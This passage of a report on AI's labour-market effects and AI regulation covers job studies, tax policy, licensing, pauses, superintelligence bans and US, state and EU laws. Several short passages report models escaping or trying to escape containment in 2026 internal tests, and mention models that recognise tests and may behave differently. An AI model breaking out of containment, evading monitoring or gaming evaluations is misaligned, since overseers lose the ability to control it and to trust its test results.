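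Richmond Fed economists Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) found in *Aggregate or Structural?* that job finding fell most among people with stable work histories in occupations highly exposed to AI. But less exposed workers accounted for about half of the overall decline since mid-2023, so AI could not explain all of it even if it caused the entire decline among exposed workers.

Older workers may suffer too. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Goldman found workers aged 35 and over fared worst after AI-related layoffs, and that finding a new job took about five weeks longer. This is consistent with the Stanford study, since older workers may be less likely to lose a job to AI but find it harder to recover when they do.

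### How to measure exposure

Most of these studies depend on a score for how exposed each occupation is to AI, and the score may be wrong. Ratings like GPT-4's describe what AI could do, so workers at a hospital and a bank might get the same score even if only the bank uses AI. Records of actual use avoid this problem, but the Anthropic index covers only Claude, and heavy use could mean either that someone is working faster or that they are about to lose the work.

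Brynjolfsson and colleagues obtained similar results with several measures, which makes it less likely that their gap came from one bad score. But *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) also used the Anthropic index and found almost the reverse. After 2023, real wage growth in highly exposed occupations was 6.7% lower, with no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok, who work for the asset manager Apollo, studied 321 occupations without focusing on young workers, which may explain why they detected no effect on employment. Their wage result needs caution because the largest declines were among low-paid service workers. Those workers had won unusually large raises just after the pandemic, and the end of that boom could look like an effect of AI.

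The table compares the main studies.

| Study | Data | Age group | Measure | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, August 2026 | US payroll records to June 2026 | All, with a focus on 22–25 | Employment by occupational exposure | 19% relative gap for young workers; no economy-wide displacement |
| Iscenko and Curto Millet, January 2026 | 238 million US job advertisements, 2019–2025 | Junior and senior jobs | Advertisements by occupational exposure | Decline began in spring 2022, before ChatGPT |
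| Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025 | Danish workers and workplaces | All, including early-career workers | Earnings, hours and jobs where AI is in use | Effects close to zero |
| Yale Budget Lab, October 2026 | US labour market data | Whole workforce | Employment and unemployment by AI use | No connection |
| Fairlie and Wu, September 2026 | US household survey to August 2026 | Graduates aged 22–25 | Unemployment, including people not searching | No significant rise in summer 2026 |
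| Orr and colleagues, September 2026 | US graduates by subject | New graduates | First employment and earnings | Employment down 5 points and earnings down 13% in the most exposed subjects |
| Kaymak, November 2026 | US movements into and out of unemployment | All, with larger effects for the young | Unemployment by occupational exposure | Longer job searches, but no faster job loss |

### Which forecasts the data can test

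The evidence so far counts against the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment. It also counts against the earliest date in Dario Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment, since unemployment did not rise noticeably in the first year. To reach even 10% by May 2030, the latest date in his forecast, the number of unemployed Americans would have to rise by about 10 million, or roughly 250,000 a month from now on. That is more than 20 times Goldman's June estimate of AI's effect, so the effect would have to accelerate dramatically for his forecast to come true.

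Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, worried that the graduates of 2026 could face the highest unemployment in years, but Fairlie and Wu found no such rise. Jensen Huang of Nvidia is also too confident when he calls talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense", because several studies have found weaker hiring in occupations exposed to AI and none has ruled out AI as a cause.

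The data can't yet show whether Yann LeCun is right to dismiss the idea that AI will eliminate 20% of jobs. Low unemployment today fits his view, but it also fits the view that companies need a few more years to adopt AI. Only 25% of US workplaces used AI in Goldman's latest figures. Most of the studies also cover years when AI was much weaker than it is now. It is also too early to check the forecasts for 2030 and 2050 that Karger and colleagues collected.

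The data also don't yet cover a recession since companies began using generative AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that Goldman's Joseph Briggs found companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. A firm may keep staff it no longer needs while business is good, then cut them when sales fall and never rehire. If workers exposed to AI lost their jobs much faster than others in the next recession, and hiring did not recover afterwards, that would be far better evidence for Amodei's view than anything available now. If their jobs returned with the economy while AI use kept spreading, LeCun's view would look much stronger.

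## Whether regulation should steer or restrict AI

A government worried about jobs could steer AI by making it cheaper to hire people, and one worried about extinction could restrict AI by banning the training of more powerful models. People who disagree about which approach is better often also disagree about how much a government can know in advance and whether it could correct a mistake later.

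### Rules that fit neither label

Governments can steer AI companies through taxes, public purchasing and liability for harm, which make some choices more profitable than others but leave companies free to build what they like. They can also restrict companies through licence requirements, pauses and bans, which are illegal to ignore.

Disclosure and audit rules are harder to classify as steering or restricting. A company that has to publish its safety tests can still release the same model, so the rule doesn't directly restrict releases. But it may steer the company, because customers, insurers and courts can use the published results. If the company also has to pass the tests before release, the audit works as a licensing requirement. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would evaluate new language models before their wide release (SiliconANGLE,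 2026). Whether this would steer or restrict companies depends on what happens to a model that does badly.

Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, argues against pre-release testing and for safety management systems (2026). Airlines already have these systems. They must continually look for hazards, record them and correct them, and a regulator checks how well they do this. Such a system would restrict an AI company's careless working methods more than it would restrict any particular model.

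### Regulating uses and leaving research free

In January 2026, Yann LeCun told a UK parliamentary group that governments should not regulate AI research and development, according to CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026). He did want rules "whenever AI is deployed and may have a big impact on people's rights". Andrew Ng similarly wrote in 2026 that people should support limits on applications that cause harm, whether or not they use AI. The essay *How should AI be regulated?* identifies Arvind Narayanan as another supporter of regulating applications.

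The same language model can write a birthday poem and rank job applicants, but only the ranking can unfairly deny someone a job. An official who handles employment discrimination already knows what an unfair ranking looks like and can test for it without understanding how the model works. Governments that regulate the uses of AI can therefore rely on their knowledge of banks, hospitals and recruitment, which they have regulated for decades, and need to know very little about future AI. Researchers also remain free to try new designs, including safer ones.

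This approach can fail if existing laws don't fit AI well. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare stretching old laws to cover AI with the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, each of which makes the next change harder. They want Congress to rebuild the regulatory system and create a new expert agency. LeCun and Ng could accept that, since a new agency could still regulate only how AI is used.

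The break-ins of summer 2026 are a more serious problem for those who want to regulate AI's uses rather than its development. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the models involved had not been released to the public, so a law about uses would have applied too late. OpenAI's researchers had left the models unmonitored, with enough time and computing power to keep trying to get out.

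Someone who wants to leave research unregulated could reply that a company should pay for the damage its experiments do, as it would if its factory exploded. Hacking laws usually require intent, which would be hard to show here, but a victim could sue for negligence without proving intent. But victims can sue only after the damage is done, and only if someone notices it. Anthropic took seven months to find a break-in by one of its own models.

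MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI experiments. Their case doesn't rely on the risk of extinction, and they call the media's attention to that risk a distraction. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs already have to meet containment standards, and hardly anyone considers them a ban on biology. LeCun's rule against regulating research is therefore too broad, even for someone who shares his view of extinction risk.

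### Steering AI towards helping workers

In *AI's Economic Reckoning*, Daron Acemoglu told Guggenheim (2026) that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. He thinks governments can influence the kind of AI that companies build before that happens. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

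Two of their imaginary tools for maintaining aircraft illustrate the difference. One gives such detailed instructions that "any kid with a screwdriver" could follow them. The other suggests tests to an experienced mechanic, handles the paperwork and creates realistic faults to practise on. Both could save an airline money, but only the second makes the mechanic's training worth more. The second tool can also be useful while it still makes mistakes, because a mechanic can catch them, whereas a fully automatic system has to be almost perfect.

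Acemoglu and his co-authors give reasons why companies build too few tools for workers. The largest AI companies expect to earn more from automation, and start-ups design products those companies might buy. Many AI researchers also regard AGI as the highest goal of their field, which draws effort away from such tools.

Governments have considerable influence as customers. Public insurance paid 43% of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023, and public money pays for about 92% of US school spending. Officials could therefore buy AI that supports nurses and teachers, or pay clinics more for using it. A 2009 law used payments and penalties to spread electronic health records from about 10% of American hospitals to nearly all in less than a decade. This is good evidence that public money can spread a technology quickly, but weaker evidence that officials can pick one that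 workers will like, since many doctors complain that electronic records gave them more paperwork.

The economist Joshua Gans objects that he doesn't know what pro-worker AI is and doubts that anyone does. A tool that lets nurses do some of a doctor's work is good for nurses but may lower doctors' pay. Acemoglu and his co-authors recognise the conflict, and count only technologies that create new tasks as unambiguously pro-worker. But they also want looser licensing rules so that nurses can take on more, which means choosing between groups of workers.

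AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) adds that technology affects jobs in messy ways that policymakers can't predict. Geoffrey Hinton's mistake about radiologists supports this, since officials who believed him in 2016 would have cut the training of doctors whom hospitals now badly need. The objection is strong against a government that tries to choose individual products. It is weaker against one that removes an existing bias, because taxes, research grants and hospital payments influence technology even when nobody has thought about their effects on workers.

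### How taxes can favour a machine

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, argue that American tax law favours machines over workers. They estimated the effective tax rate at about 25% for labour and 5% for equipment and software. As a simplified example, if taxes added those percentages to a firm's costs, a worker and a machine that could do the same task equally well for $50,000 a year before tax would cost the firm $62,500 and $52,500 respectively.

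| | Worker | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost before tax | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Tax | $12,500 | $2,500 |
| Yearly cost to the firm | $62,500 | $52,500 |

The firm will automate and save $10,000, although the machine is no cheaper to make and run than the worker is to employ. The government collects $10,000 less in tax, so the firm's whole gain comes from taxpayers. The firm would still save a little with a machine that cost $59,000 before tax, wasting $9,000 of labour and materials a year.

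Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculated that the best mix of taxes would raise employment by 4.02%, and more modest reforms by 1.14–1.96%. An earlier draft put the first figure at 6.5%, according to Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020), so the exact size deserves little weight.

In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel says he thinks the bias barely exists. The essay also appeared at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours low taxes, but his case rests on how the tax code works. A company can deduct wages from its taxable profit in the year it pays them. Parks of the Tax Foundation explains that a 2025 law permanently allowed companies to do the same with equipment and research. At a corporate tax rate of 21%, a company that spends $50,000 on either wages or a machine lowers its tax bill by $10,500. Michel calls this equal treatment,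 while Acemoglu and his co-authors consider immediate deductions a main reason equipment is taxed so lightly.

Michel accepts that payroll tax falls only on labour, but says workers mostly bear it through lower pay. In the example, if the worker accepted take-home pay of $42,000, a 25% tax would bring the firm's cost to $52,500, the same as the machine's, and the firm would have no tax reason to automate. Pay can't always fall that far, especially near the minimum wage. So part of this dispute is factual, and better evidence on who bears the taxes could narrow it.

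Supporters of steering disagree about whether to add a new tax on AI, which is different from correcting a bias in the tax code. Michel reports that Simon Johnson, one of the three economists behind the pro-worker proposal, has called a tax on computing power a "sensible policy lever to consider". Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, compare such a tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They would tax AI services that consumers buy but, for now, not the equipment. Korinek has an unpaid seat on the economic advisory council of Anthropic, which would have to pay a tax on computing power but had no say in the analysis.

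### When steering stops working

Korinek has also studied steering with Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek contrasts self-driving vehicles, which could eliminate millions of driving jobs, with devices that guide less-skilled workers through complex tasks. He suggests that applicants for public research money could be required to assess how their inventions would affect different workers.

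*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) finds that steering is worth more where the welfare system is inefficient. As technology makes labour less valuable, the benefits of steering rise at first. Past a certain point they fall, and redistributing income becomes better. For example, if a machine can do a $50,000 job for $45,000, keeping the worker costs an extra $5,000, which may be a reasonable price for avoiding unemployment. If the machine can do it for $5,000, keeping the worker costs an extra $45,000. It would be cheaper to use the machine and give the worker most of the savings.

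A government would therefore need to know roughly how close AI is to that point. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) proposes an observable signal. In its model, a government should start taxing AI when people in mental work begin to consider manual jobs. This signal is more useful than a forecast date, but if a government waited for it, passing and introducing the tax might then take years.

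Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want to steer public money towards resilience, such as better security for hospitals and power grids. This takes less foresight than choosing which inventions to fund, because a backup power supply helps whether a storm, a criminal or an AI system caused the failure. Resilience could still fail if officials protect against the wrong attack, or if the damage leaves nobody able to recover. It is therefore a very good policy for ordinary disasters, but people who expect a permanent loss of control over AI would want other measures as well.

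### Licences, pauses and a prohibition

People who want to restrict AI usually want to shift the burden of proof to the companies that build it. At present a company can build a model unless someone shows that it breaks the law. Hinton and Gary Marcus favour a licensing system like the one for new drugs, under which the company would first have to show that the model is safe.

The agency would need a test that distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones. Drug trials work because a drug's effects don't depend on whether it is being tested. Models often identify a situation as a likely test and could change their behavior, so a good result could give false reassurance. Licensing would still catch dangers that appear openly in testing, such as a model giving detailed help with a biological weapon.

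Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, would instead license the engineers who build commercial AI products. Like doctors, they would set professional standards and police themselves, which might help an engineer refuse an employer's dangerous order. But Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson cite research showing that occupational licences generally reduce competition, raise prices and have, at best, mixed effects on quality. A profession that polices itself may also protect its members.

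A pause is meant to gain time and postpones the test. Parekh reports in an AI newsletter that Dario Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers slowing down inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In that comparison, Amodei wanted to slow to about 50 km/h, but Häggström thought it would be sensible to stop.

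Häggström supposes that AI needs six more generations to become dangerously capable once it starts improving itself. A wait of 60 to 90 days per generation would then add at most 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could continue using the previous model. The delay could be valuable if safety researchers are close to a solution, but would achieve little if they need ten years. The fog comparison also leaves out how the driver would know when to start again.

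The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep control, and until the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Prince Harry and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon signed it, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement has more than 71,000 signatures.

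The best argument for a prohibition is that it would block only the most dangerous research. Doctors could keep using AI to read scans, and companies could build better tools for specific jobs. If superintelligence turned out to be safe, the ban would have delayed its benefits, a real loss to anyone who died of a disease it would have cured. But governments could still lift the ban, whereas a loss of control might be permanent.

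A ban would be hard to define. Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until a company has trained it, so the law would probably have to limit something measurable, such as the computing power used in training. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same ability with less computing power, so the limit would have to fall. A limit low enough to be safe might then also block useful models.

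The statement doesn't say who would judge whether scientists agree, either. LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky, for instance, disagree completely about how dangerous superhuman machines would be. The ban could last forever if every prominent expert has to agree, but a government that picks the experts could end it whenever it likes.

### Do rules protect large companies?

LeCun told the UK group that regulating research creates "regulatory capture by big tech", in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Fixed costs partly support his claim, because they weigh more heavily on small companies. If a rule costs $5 million a year to follow, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million spends half.

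Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting small developers. The largest companies would then bear a cost that their smaller rivals don't. But an exemption based on revenue could miss a small company with a dangerous model. One based on a model's abilities brings back the problem of measuring those abilities.

Whether a company gains from a rule also depends on the rule's details, so it matters who writes them. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. A government without its own experts may have to let the companies do so, because only they will understand the systems. Acemoglu and his co-authors want a federal AI division that can advise other agencies, which would help the government restrict AI as much as steer it.

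A lack of rules can also favour large companies. Ramzanali and Lenhart blame it for the concentration of power in search, app stores and cloud computing, the markets that AI now depends on. The risk of regulatory capture is therefore a good argument for exemptions, independent experts and competition law, but it doesn't show that having no rules would increase competition.

### Open models

LeCun's main fear about restrictions is that they would end open-source AI. He told a UN conference in 2026 that people will soon get nearly all their information through AI assistants, and that it will be dangerous for democracy and cultural diversity if a handful of American and Chinese companies control them. Belshaw (2026) published a transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI*.

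LeCun also described Project Tapestry, which he helped start so that countries and institutions can train a shared model. Each participant keeps its own data and computers, and sends the others only the numbers its part of the training produces. Anyone could then adapt the finished model to a local language or set of values. Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models, and other large technology companies likewise urged US policymakers in July not to ban such models, SiliconANGLE reported.

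Nobody can recall an open model once it has been released. If a company finds that its own chatbot helps people make weapons, it can correct the chatbot or shut it down. But once thousands of people have copied an open model, they can keep the dangerous version and train away its safeguards. LeCun answered that such dangers are "very widely overstated", but he gave no estimate of them.

His argument about democracy is strong, and people who fear that a dictator could misuse AI have reason to take it seriously. It supports having good open models from many countries, but it doesn't require every frontier model to be open from its first day. A government could allow most releases and delay only models that give substantial help with mass-casualty weapons or large cyberattacks. That compromise would fail if independent developers could soon build equally dangerous models, or if officials gradually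 widened the list of forbidden abilities.

### China

If one country restricts AI, another may simply get ahead. MacCarthy and Beier describe the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off slowing down together. The same reasoning can apply to countries. Suppose the United States and China each value a joint slowdown at 8, a joint race at 4, racing alone at 10 and slowing alone at 0. The United States does better by racing whether China slows (10 instead of 8) or races (4 instead of 0). The same is true for China, so both race and get 4 instead of the 8 they would get by slowing down together.

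The result changes if the winner might lose control of its own AI. If that danger lowers the value of racing alone from 10 to 6, each country prefers to slow down as long as the other does. Each then needs good evidence that the other is keeping its promise. Inspectors could look for large data centres and track advanced chips, but they would find it much harder to detect a better algorithm.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues. But he says Amodei does not fully support his warning that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Bauschard asks how large the lead would be, how long it would last, and why a slightly better model would outweigh factories, energy and alliances. He adds that if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh them, Americans might not control it either.

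Bauschard's last point is a strong argument against racing to superintelligence, though it doesn't apply to weaker systems that a country can control and use in war. The China objection is therefore strongest against a long American pause without an agreement. It is very weak against rules on medical algorithms or hiring software, which would not slow frontier research. A tax on computing power falls in between, because companies could build their data centres abroad.

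### Too early or too late

More than a dozen Nobel laureates signed a July 2026 statement calling for incentives and institutions to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society". Korinek was among its organisers (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), and Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also signed it (MIT Stone Center, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, the economics writer Noah Smith invoked the politician's fallacy, the mistake of reasoning that because something must be done, any available measure will do.

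Smith's warning is fair, because a statement without a specific policy can attract people who would support opposite laws. Early rules can also address the wrong problems. A law written in 2022 might have concentrated on image recognition and omitted agents. But waiting makes it more expensive to change course, because companies invest in the products that existing rules make profitable, and workers, customers and investors come to depend on those products.

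The choice depends heavily on how much damage people could repair afterwards. Suppose a $10 billion rule would prevent a disaster that has a 10% chance of happening and would do $500 billion of damage. If people could repair 90% of the damage at little cost, the expected loss from waiting would be 0.1 × $50 billion, or $5 billion, which is less than the cost of the rule. If they could repair none of it, the expected loss would be $50 billion, five times the cost of the rule.

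A badly chosen tax on equipment is fairly easy to reverse, although some investment would have moved abroad in the meantime, so economists can reasonably ask for better data before they support one. The case for waiting is much weaker when a system might copy itself beyond anyone's control. But restrictions can also be hard to reverse. A future authoritarian government could make use of an agency with power over every large computer, so anyone who designs such an agency has to limit its powers and decide in advance when they expire.

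### Which policies depend on believing in catastrophe

Many of these policies make sense to someone who dismisses extinction altogether.

| Policy | Reason without catastrophe | What belief in catastrophe adds |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on AI in hiring, lending and medicine | Biased or mistaken decisions already hurt people | Very little |
| Equal taxes on wages and equipment | Firms may automate only to save tax | Nothing |
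| Public money for AI that helps workers | Job loss and lower pay | Very little |
| Better security for hospitals and power grids | Ordinary crime and accidents | A reason to spend much more |
| Containment standards for AI experiments | The break-ins of 2026 | A reason for much stricter standards |
| Licences for frontier models | Large-scale fraud and hacking | Most of the usual case |
| A waiting period before AI helps to build its successor | More time to adapt to economic change | Nearly all of the case |
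| A prohibition on superintelligence | Mass job loss and the loss of people's political influence | The main reason for most supporters |

People sometimes favour restricting AI over steering it for reasons other than fear of extinction. Guggenheim reports that support for a moratorium on new data centres is becoming mainstream among congressional Democrats. A voter could support a moratorium because of electricity bills and local noise, and it might slow frontier AI more than a law written by people who fear an AI takeover.

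The *Statement on Superintelligence* gives reasons besides extinction, including economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties. But these reasons support a prohibition only if superintelligence is possible and someone might build it fairly soon. Someone who expects it to take 50 years would gain little from a ban today, and would lose little if the ban were narrow. LeCun has more to lose, because he wants to build machines that eventually match people in every domain, and a broad ban could cover his research long before it succeeded.

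## What laws and voluntary commitments have done so far

Most of the AI rules in force in December 2026 require companies to publish or report information. Few restrict what a company may build, and hardly any steer companies towards a particular kind of AI. California nearly adopted a much stricter law in 2024, but the states that have legislated since then have mostly copied the milder law California passed in 2025.

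### The fight over SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, probably more than any model had used by then. It would have required companies to be able to shut these models down and barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The state could have sued a company after a disaster. An early text, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also proposed a state office to review developers' yearly safety certificates.

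Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill. Gary Marcus, who thinks the extinction warnings are exaggerated, also supported it. Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it because they feared that holding companies responsible for what others did with their models would discourage them from releasing open ones.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that rules for only the largest models could give people a "false sense of security", since a smaller model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a system for something risky. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a similar complaint, that a fixed threshold could soon cover routine models while missing small, efficiently trained ones.

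Newsom then convened an expert working group, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Li helped lead the group. Newsom signed SB 53, also written by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |
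| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Public computing cluster (CalCompute) | Yes | Yes, if the legislature funds it |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Every year | No |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

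SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* treats it as a choice of transparency over control. The only part of the law meant to steer AI development is CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster.

The new law, SB 53, kept the computing threshold that Newsom had criticised. A badly placed threshold does less damage when it only determines who has to publish something, but the critics were right that this one would go out of date. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The law requires a public report only for new models above the threshold, so a company could release some of the world's best models without having to publish a report on them.

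### Three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois won't require safety plans and audits until 2028. All three laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds. Companies above these thresholds must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model.

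The legal definition of catastrophic risk covers much smaller harms than those Hinton worries about. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The harm counts only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaped control.

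Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which matters because the worst incidents of 2026 happened during companies' own tests.

But each company writes its own plan, and the laws set almost no minimum standard for what the plan must achieve. It is illegal for a company to break a promise it has published, but the company may weaken the promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks, and these laws would allow that. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still calls mandatory transparency the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

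Companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and within 15 days in California. If lives are in imminent danger, they have 24 hours. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control or theft of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

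The attack on Hugging Face in July, which injured nobody, might not have required a report to the state. Anthropic's break-ins might not have required one either, since the company found no attempt at concealment. Both companies disclosed these events publicly, but a less open company could have argued that it had no duty to report them. Even if it did file a report, the public would not see it, because all three states keep the reports confidential.

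Only Illinois requires an independent audit every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the company from tying payment to the result. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own plan, not whether its models are safe. A company with a weak plan could therefore pass, although the auditor's published report might embarrass it.

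New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model there without registering. To register, a company only has to give details of its owners and contacts and pay a share of the administrative costs, so the rule is less strict than the licence it resembles. The fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day. Fines for offences such as misleading the public or hiding an incident are larger, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

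The Trump administration opposes these laws. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that the administration may challenge some of them under a 2025 executive order. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so the administration would need a court or Congress to block them.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has much stronger restrictions. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and untargeted scraping of faces from the internet. The ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

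The act also covers general-purpose models. Companies whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold, must normally assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more, and it can order a company to withdraw a model. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, 500 times New York's highest fine for a single violation.

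LeCun and Ng prefer rules about how people use AI, but Europe has postponed many such rules. Software that sorts job applications counts as high-risk, and its makers were supposed to meet quality and oversight requirements from August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October, says those rules will apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products will follow on 2 August 2028.

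The delay happened partly because standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards and had published only one standard by October. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments delayed the act without fixing its excessive demands. The episode also shows that regulating uses of AI isn't necessarily simple, because officials may understand hiring and medicine well but still need years to agree on what a company must do.

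### The White House and Congress

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes promises of internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

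Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the accord's first deadline is 31 December, when each company must have formed a team to monitor model safety, hired an outside auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each company must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

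The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company that breaks its promise faces no penalty under it, though the Federal Trade Commission could act if the company misled customers about its safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, model evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

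That would be very hard to prove. If officials thought a model had a 5% chance of causing a disaster within two years, many people would want them to stop it, but a judge might reasonably say the danger was neither proven nor imminent. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws. The company called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Another US proposal, the GAAIA, would require assessment by an independent third party, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. The centre expects the three states to influence national policy anyway, because many developers will probably follow the strictest common standard everywhere.

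| Rule | Type | Applies from | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Disclosure, with a little steering | January 2026 | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure | January 2027 | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure, with compulsory audits | January 2027; plans and audits from 2028 | $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU bans on certain practices | Restricting | February 2025 to December 2026 | 7% of worldwide revenue or €35 million, whichever is higher |
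| EU rules for general-purpose models | Disclosure, with power to restrict | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Restricting | December 2027 and August 2028 | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Voluntary controls and audits | December 2026 and January 2027 | None |

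### Do large companies ask for strict rules?

Big AI companies have mostly lobbied against strict laws, which counts against Ng's claim that they spread fear to win rules that hurt their competitors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes that reduced the state's power to act before any harm had happened, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2023 Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act while its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called for regulation.

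The state laws also became weaker during the legislative process. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version of California's bill required annual audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement, and Anthropic then endorsed the bill. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. After industry pressure, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a text much closer to California's.

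*Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications and trade secrets. Clear qualifications for auditors could improve the law, so a change that a company requests doesn't necessarily weaken it. The bill still requires audits, which suggests that a company can accept a fairly demanding rule when it has some say over the details.

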